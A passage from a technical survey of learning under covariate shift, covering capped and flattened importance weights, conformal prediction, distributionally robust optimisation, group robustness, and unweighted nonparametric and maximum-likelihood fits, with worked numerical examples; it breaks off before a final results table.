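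Wang and Goel apply capping to conformal prediction, a method that gives a set of possible labels instead of a single prediction. For a numerical label, the analyst can measure the size of a model's errors on held-out examples and find the threshold that 80% of them do not exceed. An interval extending that far on either side of each new prediction then contains the true label about 80% of the time, and this share is called the coverage. To handle covariate shift, weighted conformal prediction weights the held-out errors by the density ratio before finding the threshold.

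A single example can ruin the threshold even if the weights are exact. In a case based on Wang and Goel's, the model's errors are smallest in a region with a training probability of one in a million. The target consists of 90% ordinary training inputs and 10% inputs from this region, so the weight is about 100,000 inside the region and 0.9 outside it. With 10,000 held-out examples, there is a 1% chance that at least one falls in the region. If one does, it carries 92% of the total weight, so it alone sets the threshold for 90% coverage. The intervals are then too narrow for every input outside the region, and coverage falls to about 10%.

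Capping the weights at 10 prevents this, but it also hides nearly all of the extra 10% of the target. Wang and Goel compensate by aiming for higher coverage. The correction is the average amount by which the true weights exceed the cap:

Δ_B = E_train[max(w(x) − B, 0)] = 1 − E_train[min(w(x), B)].

The second form follows because the true weights average 1. The analyst can therefore estimate Δ_B from how far the average capped weight falls below 1. Here Δ_B is about 0.1, so an analyst who wants 80% coverage would aim for 90%, and one who wants 90% would need to aim for 100%, which requires intervals that include every label. The correction is therefore practical only if the target has little probability in excess of the cap.

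Wang and Goel also learn the weights from samples. They cap every candidate ratio at B before fitting and then choose the candidate with the lowest least-squares loss. Capping only after fitting may be too late. If the target sample includes inputs from the rare region and the training sample does not, an uncapped fit can produce the largest weight allowed. In Wang and Goel's example, this happens at least 23% of the time over a wide range of sample sizes. The average absolute error of the weights is then 1.8, and the largest possible difference between two valid ratios on this measure is 2.

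If the candidates include the true ratio, the method guarantees with high probability that coverage is at least the requested level and exceeds it by at most 2Δ_B + 12ε, where the analyst chooses the accuracy ε. The number of samples needed depends on B, ε, the confidence level and the complexity of the candidates, but not on the higher moments of the true ratio. This number can still be impractically large. For B = 5, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 at each stage, the constants in the proofs give 35 million labelled examples and more than 10^15 unlabelled training inputs.

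No fixed cap B makes Δ_B small for every pair of distributions. If a group makes up half the target and a tiny share p of the training data, then Δ_B is 1/2 − pB, which approaches 1/2 for any B as p shrinks. Cross-validation is unreliable for choosing B because the held-out loss contains squared weights and varies widely between samples. Wang and Goel instead add a penalty that grows with B. A penalty strength of 0.5 worked across sample sizes in a simulation with two normal distributions, but the analyst still has to choose the strength.

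### Experiments with capped prediction sets

The method did much better in experiments than these sample sizes suggest. Wang and Goel tested it on wildlife camera photographs labeled with 182 species, using different camera locations for the training and target data. They ran 30 trials, aiming for 80% coverage. Unweighted conformal prediction fell well short on average. Ordinary weighting and capped weighting both averaged close to 80%, and capped weighting varied least from trial to trial. But coverage fell well below 80% with caps of 40 and 80.

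In a simulation with 100-dimensional normal inputs and 600 examples, coverage again varied much less with capped than with uncapped weights. It varied more as the cap rose from 2.5 to 20, but the lowest caps slightly reduced average coverage.

The third experiment predicted violent crime rates in US communities. Wang and Goel trained on communities where one racial group's share of residents was at or below the median and tested on those above it. When the group was Hispanic or Asian residents, coverage under capped weighting was close to 80% and varied little, while coverage under ordinary weighting varied greatly. When the group was Black residents, coverage was far too low for every method except ordinary weighting and capped weighting with a high cap. Wang and Goel suggest that the candidates did not include a good approximation to the true ratio. The guarantee allows for this error,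 but the analyst cannot estimate it from the data.

### Flattening the weights

An analyst can also raise every weight to a power between 0 and 1, where 0 gives an unweighted fit and 1 gives full reweighting. For the normal distributions with a shift of five standard deviations, a power of 1/2 fits the model to a normal distribution centred halfway between the training and target means. Once the weights are rescaled to average 1, their second moment falls from 7 × 10^10 to about 520, and the effective size of 10,000 training examples rises from almost nothing to 19. However, the model is fitted to the wrong population, which in large samples matters only if the model is misspecified.

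Shimodaira's criterion selects a single power. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, fit a linear regression for each of several powers and average the fitted models. Their criterion scores an average by how close its predictions on the target inputs are to those of the fully weighted model, with a penalty for variance. When the linear model is misspecified, the method's excess error approaches that of the best possible average of the candidates. When the model is correctly specified and the penalty grows with the sample size, the average concentrates on powers near 0.

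These guarantees assume a bounded ratio, so they do not apply when the weights have no upper limit. The ratio is also bounded in the two main simulations, because the training distribution is wider than the target. In the harder simulation, the largest possible weight is about 69 and the second moment of the weights is about 11, so 200 training examples give an effective sample size of about 18. The averaged model was competitive throughout. The unweighted model did particularly well with few examples and noisy labels, while stronger weighting became more useful as the noise fell.

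Zhang and colleagues also predicted birth weights in the United States, using labelled records from 2016 and a target population from 2024. They compared each method's squared error with that of the best method in each of 1,000 trials. The average gaps, in hundredths of a squared kilogram, were:

| Labelled examples | Unweighted | Fully weighted | Weighted and capped | Averaged over powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
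| 50 | 1.117 | 1.423 | 1.421 | 1.031 |
| 100 | 0.261 | 0.349 | 0.347 | 0.217 |
| 150 | 0.113 | 0.183 | 0.182 | 0.077 |
| 200 | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.097 | 0.051 |

Capping the estimated weights at their 90th percentile reduced the gap by less than 2% at every sample size, and the capped model still did worse than the unweighted one. Capping did not help in the simulation by Cortes and colleagues either. A cap at a fixed percentile always changes the same share of the weights, whether or not those weights are large enough to cause problems.

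## A target known only to be part of the training population

Capping or flattening the weights still requires estimating them. An analyst can avoid estimating the ratio by assuming a limit on how far the target lies from the training distribution, then calculating the highest loss any target within that limit could have. This requires labelled training examples but no target data. Because the result covers every target within the limit, it is often far higher than the loss on the actual target.

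### The worst share of the training population

Suppose an analyst trains a model on patients from a whole region, for use at a clinic that will treat a tenth of them. Nobody knows which tenth. Even so, no kind of patient can be more than ten times as common at the clinic as in the region. In general, if the target makes up a share α of the training population, then

p_train(x) = α · p_target(x) + (1 − α) · p_rest(x),

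where p_rest is the distribution of everyone else. The last term cannot be negative, so w(x) is at most 1/α. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, show that the converse also holds. If no weight exceeds 1/α, subtracting α · p_target from p_train leaves nothing negative, so the target is a subgroup of at least that share. A bounded ratio with B = 1/α is therefore the same assumption. The subgroup need not have a simple description, since it can be any selection of people.

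The worst possible target gives weight 1/α to the inputs with the highest losses and 0 to the rest. The worst target loss is therefore the average over the worst share α of inputs, which analysts in finance know as the conditional value at risk. It equals the smallest value, over all thresholds η, of

η + E_train[max(L(x) − η, 0)]/α.

Suppose a classifier has a training error of 5% and every input has a single correct label, so each loss is 0 or 1. If α is 0.5, the worst half of the inputs contains all the errors, which make up 10% of that half. If α is 0.1, they make up 50% of the worst tenth. If α is 0.05, the target could consist entirely of misclassified inputs, so the bound is vacuous.

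With such losses, the bound is the training error divided by α, so it is useful only when the training error is below α. This is why capping the weights at 2 guaranteed nothing in the unknown-half example.

### A limit on the second moment

An analyst may prefer to limit the second moment of the weights. Write it as 1 + ρ, so that ρ is the variance of the weights and is 0 when nothing shifts. The Cauchy-Schwarz argument that limited how far the means can differ also applies to the loss:

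E_target[L] − E_train[L] = E_train[(w − 1) · (L − E_train[L])] ≤ √ρ · (standard deviation of L in training).

For the classifier with 5% error, the standard deviation of the loss is √(0.05 × 0.95), or about 0.218. The bound is 27% for ρ = 1 and reaches 100% at ρ = 19.

The inequality becomes an equality when w − 1 is proportional to the loss minus its average. If ρ is too large, this would require negative weights for low-loss inputs. *Achieving First-Order Statistical Improvements in Data-Driven Optimization* (2026) gives the corresponding condition, that the formula is exact whenever the ban on negative weights has no effect. Here the formula is exact up to ρ = 19. At ρ = 1, the worst target weights each error by 5.4 and everything else by 0.77.

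A subgroup of share α has a second moment of at most 1/α, so ρ is at most 1/α − 1. This allows a comparison of the two bounds:

| Share α | Largest weight | ρ | Bound from the largest weight | Bound from ρ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 10% | 27% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 4 | 25% | 49% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 9 | 50% | 70% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 19 | 100% | 100% |

The largest weight gives the better bound when it is known, but the second moment can still give a useful one when the weights have no upper limit. For the earlier shift of 0.05 standard deviations between two normal distributions, the second moment gives a bound of 6.1% for the same classifier.

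### Training against the worst case

Distributionally robust optimisation, or DRO, chooses the model whose worst-case loss within the limit is lowest. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, study it for limits on various f-divergences, including the second moment. Their training procedure for larger data sets repeats three steps:

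1. Calculate the current model's loss on each training example.
2. Find the weights within the limit that make the average loss as large as possible.
3. Adjust the model to reduce this weighted loss.

So the method is still a form of reweighting, but the weights come from the model's own losses instead of target inputs.

One of their examples is estimating a single number under squared error. Suppose 90% of observations scatter around 0 and 10% around 10. The ordinary estimate is the average, 1. As α shrinks towards 0, the robust estimate moves to 5, halfway between the groups, without using group labels.

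This protection can require more data. If the function f in the divergence grows like u^k, the error in the worst-case loss shrinks like n^(−1/2) when k is at least 2, but only like n^(−(k−1)/k) when k is between 1 and 2. With k = 1.5, halving the error takes eight times as many examples instead of four times as many. Duchi and Namkoong prove that no method can do better, apart from logarithmic factors. A smaller k permits larger weights on rare examples, so the worst-case loss depends more on losses that appear in few samples.

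### Shifts in the inputs only

Most work on distributionally robust optimization (DRO) lets the joint distribution of inputs and labels shift. Under covariate shift, only the input distribution can shift, and Duchi and colleagues show that ignoring this restriction makes the bound too pessimistic when labels are noisy.

Suppose the classifier's 5% error comes from random mistakes in the labels, equally common at every input. Then L(x) is 5% everywhere, and no change in the distribution of inputs can raise the target error above 5%. With α = 0.1, the usual method gives a worst case of 50%, because it picks out the individual examples that are mislabelled.

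In an example from Duchi and colleagues, 15% of inputs lie between −1 and 0 and have the label −x exactly. The other 85% lie between 0 and 1 and have the label x plus standard normal noise. Predicting x for every input gives an average absolute error of 1 on the small group and 0.80 on the large one, where noise causes all of the error. The 15% of inputs with the highest expected error have an average error of 1.16. The 15% of individual examples with the highest error average 1.89, but about three quarters of them come from the large group and are included only because of noise.

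The analyst needs the expected loss L(x) at each input but observes only one noisy loss. If several people can label the same input, averaging the loss over their labels gives an estimate of L(x). With n inputs and m labels for each, the error in the estimated worst case shrinks at the rate 1/√min(n, m). Halving that error can therefore take four times as many inputs and four times as many labels for each, or 16 times as many labels in total.

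Many inputs, such as a patient's history, occur only once. For such inputs, Duchi and colleagues assume that the expected loss varies smoothly and require the worst-case weights to vary smoothly too, so that the weights cannot concentrate on isolated noisy examples. At best, their error bound shrinks like n^(−1/(d+1)) for n examples in d dimensions. For d = 10, halving the bound takes about 2,000 times as many examples, compared with four times as many for ordinary training or for DRO with joint shifts.

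That rate may be too pessimistic. Duchi and colleagues also prove that, in any dimension, the true worst case exceeds their estimate by at most an amount that shrinks like n^(−1/4). In a 50-dimensional simulation, their method did better than both alternatives on the worst 5% of inputs once it had more than 1,000 examples.

They also predicted reoffending from COMPAS, a data set of criminal records. For each of seven attributes, such as age or sex, they divided the test data into two groups and recorded the error on the group with the higher error. Ordinary training had errors of about 38% for six attributes and 45% for the seventh, which separated young people from the rest. DRO with joint shifts increased the error for every attribute, by 4 to 11 percentage points in one version and 1 to 7 in another. The better of two input-only versions reduced the error by 1 to 3 points for six attributes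 and made almost no difference for the seventh.

The input-only bound assumes covariate shift, which may not hold here because unrecorded circumstances such as income affect reoffending and differ between groups. Duchi and colleagues therefore allow the expected loss at an input to differ by up to δ between people with different unrecorded circumstances. This can raise the worst case by at most δ, but the analyst must also justify the value chosen for δ.

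### When the robust classifier is the ordinary one

The bounds for the classifier with 5% error depended only on its training error. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, show that this undermines DRO for classification. If every loss is 0 or 1, the worst-case weights are the same for all misclassified examples and the same for all correctly classified ones. The worst-case error then rises with the training error until it reaches 100%. So whichever f-divergence the analyst limits, minimizing the worst-case error selects the classifier with the lowest training error, unless every classifier's worst-case error is 100%.

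In practice, people train classifiers with smooth substitutes for the error rate, such as cross-entropy. Hu and colleagues prove that the problem remains. With an unlimited choice of classifiers and exact knowledge of the training distribution, DRO still has a solution that makes the same decisions as the best ordinary classifier. With limited data and two classes, any solution of DRO is a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss, which gives outliers more influence. On all eight data sets in their main comparison, DRO had a higher ordinary test error than ordinary training.

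The argument requires losses of 0 or 1 and weights that can differ freely between examples. Averaging over label noise, as Duchi and colleagues do, produces expected losses between 0 and 1, so two classifiers with the same training error can have different worst-case losses. But if each input has only one correct label, restricting the shift to the inputs does not affect the argument.

### Groups named in advance

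Hu and colleagues recommend dividing the data into groups and allowing only their proportions to change. All examples in a group then have the same weight. If ρ is small enough that no weight becomes negative, the worst case is

overall error + √ρ · (standard deviation of the groups' error rates).

The two age groups show the difference this makes. Suppose old people make up at most half the target, so that no weight exceeds 5. Classifier A is the earlier model, and classifier B makes slightly more errors but spreads them evenly:

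| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Error on the young | 5% | 8% |
| Error on the old | 25% | 8% |
| Training error | 7% | 8% |
| Worst case over any fifth of the population | 35% | 40% |
| Worst case if only the age shares change | 15% | 8% |

DRO selects A, as ordinary training does, unless the groups are named, in which case it selects B. A's restricted worst-case error of 15% is also its true error on the earlier target, because that target has the largest permitted share of old people.

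A common version, group DRO, allows the groups to be mixed in any proportions. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) notes that the worst mixture is then always a single group, so the method minimises the loss of the worst-performing group. For A, that loss is 25%.

In Hu and colleagues' experiments, structured DRO usually reduced the worst-case error but raised the ordinary error. On census income data, with the two classes as groups, the worst-case error fell from 30.4% to 19.1%, while the ordinary error rose from 15.3% to 18.7%. Unrestricted DRO left the worst-case error at 30.4%.

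Recent results show larger gains, even without group labels. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, adapted a model pretrained to make predictions from tabular data. They formed groups by clustering the training examples within each class. Over five benchmarks, average worst-group accuracy was 48.0% with ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model and 69.0% with group DRO. When they adjusted only 0.016% of the parameters, it was 72.6% with DRO and 47.3% without it.

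Not all of these gains concern covariate shift. The test groups combine an attribute with the label, so changing their proportions can also change how often an input has each label. The gains also did not extend to every data set. When Kim and colleagues predicted incomes within Massachusetts, their group DRO method reduced worst-group accuracy from 77.0% to 70.9%, although the average over three states rose from 66.8% to 71.1%.

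Other studies found smaller improvements. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that group DRO raised average group accuracy on most data sets, but usually by less than two other correction methods did. In one synthetic task, group DRO corrected about half the errors on minority examples but lowered accuracy on the majority groups. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies the idea to a language model solving mathematics problems. The success rate on the worst group of problems rose from 33.9% to 37.7% with groups based on problem class, and to 39.6% with the paper's own version.

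Relying on named groups also leaves the model vulnerable to changes within a group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested this on bird photographs by changing the mix of species within the minority group. Most existing methods lost considerable worst-group accuracy, and for one method it fell by about 35%. The paper's method allows for limited shifts within groups as well as between them, so the analyst has a second limit to choose.

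### Justifying the limit

Since samples are not enough to establish α or ρ, the limit has to come from outside knowledge, such as how the target population arises. If the regional records cover everyone who could attend the clinic, a count of its patients is enough to justify α = 0.1, no matter how doctors choose whom to refer. This doesn't work if the clinic also accepts people from elsewhere.

If no such count exists, the analyst can decide which groups to protect. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) suggests using the smallest group that matters as a guide to α. For a data set on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over gives α = 5%. Choosing α this way protects groups of that size from poor performance, but it is no evidence that the target will be one of them.

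If the subgroup could be any selection of patients, an α that small would make the bound vacuous for the classifier with 5% error. Li, Namkoong and Xia therefore consider only subgroups defined by chosen attributes, such as age and race. They first estimate the expected loss for each combination of attributes, then average it over the fraction α of patients for whom it is highest. If a classifier's errors are spread evenly over those attributes, its worst-case error is close to its training error, even at α = 5%. But the bound no longer covers shifts in other variables that affect the loss.

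They also suggest starting from the largest acceptable loss and reporting the smallest α that keeps the worst-case loss within that limit. If an error rate of 20% is acceptable, the classifier with 5% training error is acceptable for any subgroup that makes up at least a quarter of the training population. Someone who knows the clinic can then judge whether its patients are such a subgroup, which is easier than judging a divergence.

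A value of ρ is harder to defend directly, but an analyst can calculate it from limits on the sizes of known groups. If only the proportions change,

ρ = Σ (target share − training share)² / training share,

where the sum covers all the groups. Suppose population forecasts show that old people will make up at most 30% of patients, compared with 10% in training. Then ρ is at most 0.04/0.1 + 0.04/0.9, or 0.44, and the worst case for classifier A is 11%. The forecast justifies the limit on age. The analyst must still argue that nothing else relevant changes within each age group.

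Without such knowledge, analysts rely on heuristics. Duchi and Namkoong call the right choice of ρ an open question. They suggest splitting the training data into groups by label value and choosing the ρ that does best on the worst held-out group, or tuning ρ on a small sample from a population known to be difficult. *Robust Validation* (2020) offers a method for estimating plausible amounts of shift, and describes it as heuristic. Variation in past data is a reasonable guide if future shifts resemble past ones, but it does not limit how large a new kind of shift could be.

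An error in α may do little harm. In a simulation by Duchi and colleagues, the minority made up 15% of the data but the method assumed α = 0.3, and its loss still stayed within 1.2 times that of the best possible model for all the subgroup sizes they tested. However, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, derive bounds on the target loss in which a larger limit on the shift covers more shifts but adds a growing penalty. They measure shift by how far probability has to move between inputs, not by weights, but the trade-off is similar.

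Choosing the wrong kind of limit can be worse than choosing a limit of the wrong size. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) gives an example of a company deciding how much stock to order. An order that is robust under one kind of limit is less robust than the ordinary solution when robustness is measured with a limit on the second moment.

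## Smooth or correctly modelled labels, where unweighted training can suffice

If no weight exceeds B, a classifier's target error is at most B times its training error. This worst-case bound applies even when the target is unknown, and it becomes useful when the training error is very small. A learner that can bring its training error close to zero therefore needs neither weights nor target inputs. Ben-David calls methods that only learn the training task "conservative" and remarks that guarantees for them show when adaptation is not needed.

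Noisy labels can make this bound useless, because they keep the training error well above zero. Regression offers a way round the problem. Let f(x) be the average label at x and f̂(x) the model's prediction. The expected squared error at x is the variance of the noise plus (f̂(x) − f(x))², and only the second part, the excess error, depends on the model. Xu, Yu and Huang (2025), in *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios*, apply the inequality to this part alone:

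E_target[(f̂ − f)²] ≤ B · E_train[(f̂ − f)²].

The right-hand side can shrink to zero however noisy the labels are, provided the learner can approximate f. The model must be compared with f itself, not with the best model in a limited class. A model can match the best straight line's average error over the training distribution by doing better than the line in one region and worse in another, and the target may contain only the second region.

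So an analyst who does not know the ratio can instead make an assumption under which f is learnable. Without such an assumption, the lower bound for the unknown half applies even when B is 2.

### Copying the nearest label

The simplest such assumption is that nearby inputs usually have the same label. Ben-David, Urner and Shalev-Shwartz asked in *Domain adaptation* (2012) whether a larger sample can make up for coming from the wrong distribution. Their method gives each target input the label of the nearest training input.

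Requiring a minimum distance between all inputs with different labels would force the data into well-separated clusters, which Ben-David considers unrealistically optimistic. The theorem therefore allows some exceptions. Let q(r) be the share of target inputs that lie within distance r of an input with a different label. (If labels are noisy, the condition applies to the probability of label 1, which must rarely change faster than 1/r per unit of distance.) For inputs in a d-dimensional unit cube and n training examples, the expected target error is at most

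2e* + q(r) + 4B√d / (r · n^(1/(d+1))),

for every r, where e* is the lowest achievable target error. The factor of 2 arises because the copied label can be wrong too. With 10% label noise, a copied label disagrees with the true one 18% of the time even if the neighbour is in exactly the same place.

B limits the ratio of target to training probability for boxes, not single points, and the following argument shows why that is enough. Suppose labels have no noise and no target input in a unit square lies within 0.1 of a differently labelled input. Divide the square into 225 equal boxes, each with a diagonal below 0.1. If a target input shares its box with a training input, its nearest training input is less than 0.1 away and so has the same label. A box with target probability p has training probability at least p/B, so the chance that it contains none of the n training inputs is at most exp(−pn/B).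 The box therefore adds at most p · exp(−pn/B) to the expected error. This is never more than B/(e · n), where e is about 2.718, so the total expected error is at most 225 · B/(e · n). For B = 2, about 1,700 training examples keep the expected error below 10%.

This argument uses the ratio only for 225 boxes, and an analyst can estimate those 225 ratios from samples. It would also work for a finely spaced version of the alternating points, since each box would contain about as many odd points as even ones. Requiring the limit to hold for arbitrarily small boxes would again impose it at single points, at least for distributions with densities.

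The theorem's bound is much looser in this example and requires 1.4 billion examples for the same guarantee. But the direct argument also becomes useless as the dimension grows. In ten dimensions, it needs about 10^15 boxes and 8 × 10^15 examples. Halving the last term of the theorem's bound takes 8 times as many examples in two dimensions, 2,048 times as many in ten, and 2^101 times as many in 100.

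Copied labels also help when the final classifier must be simple, for instance so that people can interpret it. Ben-David gives an example in which many straight-line classifiers do equally well on the training distribution, but the best one for the target depends on where most target inputs lie, which the analyst cannot learn from any amount of training data. The analyst can instead give each target input the label of its nearest training point and fit the simple classifier to these labelled inputs. This adapts the classifier to the target without estimating a density ratio.

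### How many training inputs lie nearby

For regression, Pathak, Ma and Wainwright (2022), in *A new similarity measure for covariate shift with applications to nonparametric regression*, measure shift by the number of training inputs near a typical target input. They define

R(h) = E_target[ 1 / p_train(ball of radius h around x) ].

Their estimator predicts the average label of all training examples within distance h. If f changes by at most L per unit of distance and never exceeds M in absolute value, and the noise has variance at most σ², the expected squared error on the target is at most a constant times

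L²h² + (M² + σ²) · R(h)/n.

The first term is the bias from averaging over a ball. The second depends on the number of labels averaged, which is about n times the ball's training probability.

This measure can stay small even when the weights are unbounded. Suppose target inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, while training inputs have density 3x², which makes them rare near 0. The weight is 1/(3x²), and its second moment is infinite. But R(h) is only about 0.53/h² for small h, so choosing h in proportion to n^(−1/4) makes the error shrink like n^(−1/2). Halving the error then takes four times as many examples, compared with 2.8 times without any shift. If we swap the training and target distributions, no weight exceeds 3 and the rate is the same as without shift.

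Kpotufe and Martinet's earlier measure, the transfer exponent, depends on the target input with the fewest training inputs around it. In this example it gives a rate of only n^(−2/5), because it treats the whole target like the region near 0. Pathak and colleagues average over the target instead. They also prove that, among shifts for which R(h) grows at a given rate, no estimator has a better worst-case rate. According to *Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under Covariate Shift* (2026), Zamolodtchikov has since used a related notion, the transfer function, to derive the best possible rates with labelled samples from both distributions.

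When no weight exceeds B, n training examples are equivalent to n/B labelled target examples in these bounds. The squared error then shrinks like (B/n)^(2/(d+2)), so shift increases the required sample size only by a constant factor. The dimension d has a much larger effect, since halving the squared error takes 64 times as many examples when d is 10.

### Kernel regression without weights

Kernel methods can exploit more smoothness than local averages. Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2023), in *Optimally Tackling Covariate Shift in RKHS-Based Nonparametric Regression*, study kernel ridge regression, which minimises the average squared training error plus a penalty γ‖g‖² over functions g in a kernel space. They assume that f belongs to the space. If no weight exceeds B, the unweighted fit has, with high probability, a squared error on the target of at most

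4γB‖f‖² + 80σ²B · (log n/n) · Σ_j e_j/(e_j + γB).

The e_j are the kernel's eigenvalues, which shrink quickly if the kernel strongly favours smooth functions. A larger penalty increases the first term, the bias, and reduces the second, which comes from noise.

The best penalty depends on B. If e_j = 1/j², the best penalty is proportional to B^(−1/3), so it is half as large when B = 8 as it is without shift. It is smaller under shift because some regions that are common in the target supply few training examples, and a strong penalty would outweigh the evidence from them. With the best penalty, the error shrinks like (B/n)^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor. Even a method that knows the weights cannot improve on this in the worst case by more than that factor and a constant.

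The constants are too large for the bound to guarantee much at ordinary sample sizes. With 8,000 examples, a noise variance of 1 and ‖f‖ = 1, the bound is 0.77 without shift and 2.2 for B = 5. Predicting 0 everywhere would already keep the error to at most 1.

How the analyst limits complexity also matters. Without shift, an analyst who knows that ‖f‖ is at most 1 can choose the function with the lowest training error among those with norm at most 1. Ma and colleagues construct shifts for which this does badly. When B grows like n^(2/3), the constrained fit's worst-case error never shrinks, while the error of ridge regression falls like n^(−2/9). In their simulations, the successful ridge fits had norms well above that of f, and the constraint excludes such functions even though they fit the target better. Their lower bound for the constrained fit, of order B³/n², exceeds the ridge rate only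 when B is above roughly n^(4/7), although they describe the problem as arising over a broad range of B. For 10,000 examples, ignoring constants, the range from n^(4/7) to n^(2/3) is about 190 to 460.

Choosing the penalty still requires some knowledge of B. *Optimal Neural Estimation for High-Dimensional Nonparametric Regression under Multisource Covariate Shift* (2026) describes a method by Wang that avoids this requirement by selecting the penalty with pseudo-labels, which are predicted labels for unlabelled target inputs. The method achieves nearly optimal rates.

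When the weights have no upper limit but have a finite second moment S, Ma and colleagues return to reweighting and cap the known weights at √(nS), which is 316 for n = 10,000 and S = 10. In a space of dimension D, the error is then of order σ² · S · D · log³(n)/n. Apart from logarithms, this is the best possible rate, and it improves on the √(SD/n) from the bound of Cortes and colleagues. For the same n, with S = D = 10 and σ = 1, the two rates are 0.01 and 0.1 if the logarithmic factor is left out, but log³(n) is about 780 at this sample size. Their argument for unweighted regression does not extend to this case, but Ma and colleagues do not prove that unweighted regression fails.

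### When the model is correct

Shift can be much less harmful if f has a known form with a fixed number of parameters. Tian shows that the true parameters minimise the expected negative log-likelihood at every input. They are therefore the best parameters for any distribution of inputs, including the training and target distributions.

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation Is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, work out how fast ordinary maximum likelihood approaches them. For large enough samples, the excess loss on the target is at most of order

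Tr( I_target · I_train⁻¹ ) / n,

apart from a logarithmic factor. I_train and I_target are Fisher information matrices, which measure how strongly the log-likelihood depends on each parameter at typical training and target inputs. The inverse of I_train gives the variance of the estimated parameters, and I_target converts that variance into target loss. Ge and colleagues also prove that no method can do better by more than a constant factor, even one designed for the exact pair of input distributions. Shimodaira had shown that unweighted maximum likelihood was the best of the weighted versions in large samples. This result covers all methods and requires no limit on the ratio.

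For linear regression with standard normal training inputs, the trace is the number of coordinates plus the squared length of the shift. With a shift of half a standard deviation in each of 100 coordinates, it is 100 + 25 = 125. The shift therefore raises the error of the unweighted fit by only 25%, although the second moment of the weights is 7 × 10^10. Even for a mild shift of half a standard deviation in a single coordinate, the large-sample error of weighted least squares is 1.6 times that of the unweighted fit.

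A correct model can remove the need for training and target inputs to overlap. Suppose training inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, target inputs are uniform between 10 and 11, and the true relation is a straight line. The average squared error of the fitted line on the target is then about 1,202σ²/n, compared with 2σ²/n without shift, where σ² is the noise variance and n is the number of training examples. With 10,000 examples, the error under shift is about 12% of the noise variance. But the training data cannot show whether the relation stays straight above 1.

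The results of Ge and colleagues apply only above a minimum sample size. In the example with 100 coordinates, that minimum is about 47,500, ignoring constants and logarithms. For a similar logistic regression, it is above 10^12, though they acknowledge that this threshold may be far from tight.

### A line fitted to a curve

Now suppose the model is wrong. Training inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, target inputs are uniform between 0.5 and 1, and labels equal x² plus noise with variance 1. The weight is 2 above 0.5 and 0 below it.

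The best line for the training distribution is x − 1/6. It is too shallow for the upper half of the curve, and its squared error there is 0.0056. Reweighting gives the line 1.5x − 0.54, with a target error of 0.00035, or one sixteenth as much. However, it uses only half the examples, which doubles the error due to noise from 2/n to 4/n. A third option is to fit a quadratic without weights. That model is correct, so its only error is the 3/n due to noise. The total excess errors are approximately:

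| Training examples | Line, unweighted | Line, weighted | Quadratic, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.026 | 0.040 | 0.030 |
| 1,000 | 0.0076 | 0.0043 | 0.0030 |
| 10,000 | 0.0058 | 0.00075 | 0.00030 |

In the smallest sample, the unweighted line is best even though it is the wrong model, because noise matters more than bias there. The quadratic beats the weighted line at every sample size, so an analyst who can find the correct model gains more from using it than from weighting the line. If the analyst has to use a line, perhaps because people need to read it, weighting starts to help at around 380 examples.

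Ge and colleagues give a finite-sample guarantee for weighted maximum likelihood when the model is misspecified and the density ratio is bounded. They also construct a case in which no method improves on weighted maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor.

Flexible models can be misspecified too. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and Kanagawa, 2023) shows that if f lies outside the kernel space, kernel ridge regression also needs weights to find the best approximation to f under the target distribution. As *Computational Efficiency under Covariate Shift in Kernel Ridge Regression* (2025) summarises this result, the unweighted fit does not converge to that approximation.

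Ge and colleagues argue that correct specification is increasingly realistic because modern models are so expressive. Large models are plausibly expressive enough, but the paper's theorem also assumes many more examples than parameters. This assumption often fails for large neural networks, and importance weights can behave differently when it does.

### Ratios with thin tails

Xu and colleagues study when a flexible model fitted without weights still works if the ratio has no upper limit. Suppose training inputs have density exp(−x) for x above 0 and target inputs have density x · exp(−x). The weight is then x, which exceeds log n with probability 1/n in training. For n = 10,000, log n is about 9.2. Where the weight is below a cutoff of order log n, the inequality from the start of this section applies with the cutoff in place of B. Inputs with larger weights are so rare that they add little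 to the error, provided the model's predictions don't become too large.

The target error is therefore at most the training error times a slowly growing factor, plus a small remainder. Xu and colleagues prove this under three sets of conditions:

| Ratio | Training inputs | Factor, apart from constants |
|---|---|---|
| Exponentially thin tail | No further condition | log n |
| Grows at most like a power m of the input, finite second moment | Exponentially thin tail | (log n)^m |
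| Grows at most exponentially with the input, finite second moment | Tail as thin as a normal distribution's | exp(c · √(log n)) |

Two normal distributions with different means meet the last set of conditions. The factor grows more slowly than any power of n, but it can still be very large because c depends on the shift. The factor is roughly the weight of the most extreme input in a training sample. With 10,000 inputs, it is about 8 for a shift of half a standard deviation and about 8,000 for a shift of five standard deviations. A correct linear model would lose far less, because a flexible model's largest errors may fall where the weights are large.

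For neural networks, the result implies that the target error of unweighted training shrinks at nearly the best possible rate. The gap is a factor of at least (log n)^9, which is more than 400 million for 10,000 examples, so the bound shows how the error scales with n but not how large it is.

The simulations are more informative about ordinary sample sizes. Xu and colleagues used five independent inputs with gamma distributions, shifted so that the second moment of the weights is 6. They fitted the same kind of network without weights, with the true weights and with weights that another network had estimated using 500 unlabelled target inputs. The average squared errors on the target over 100 trials included:

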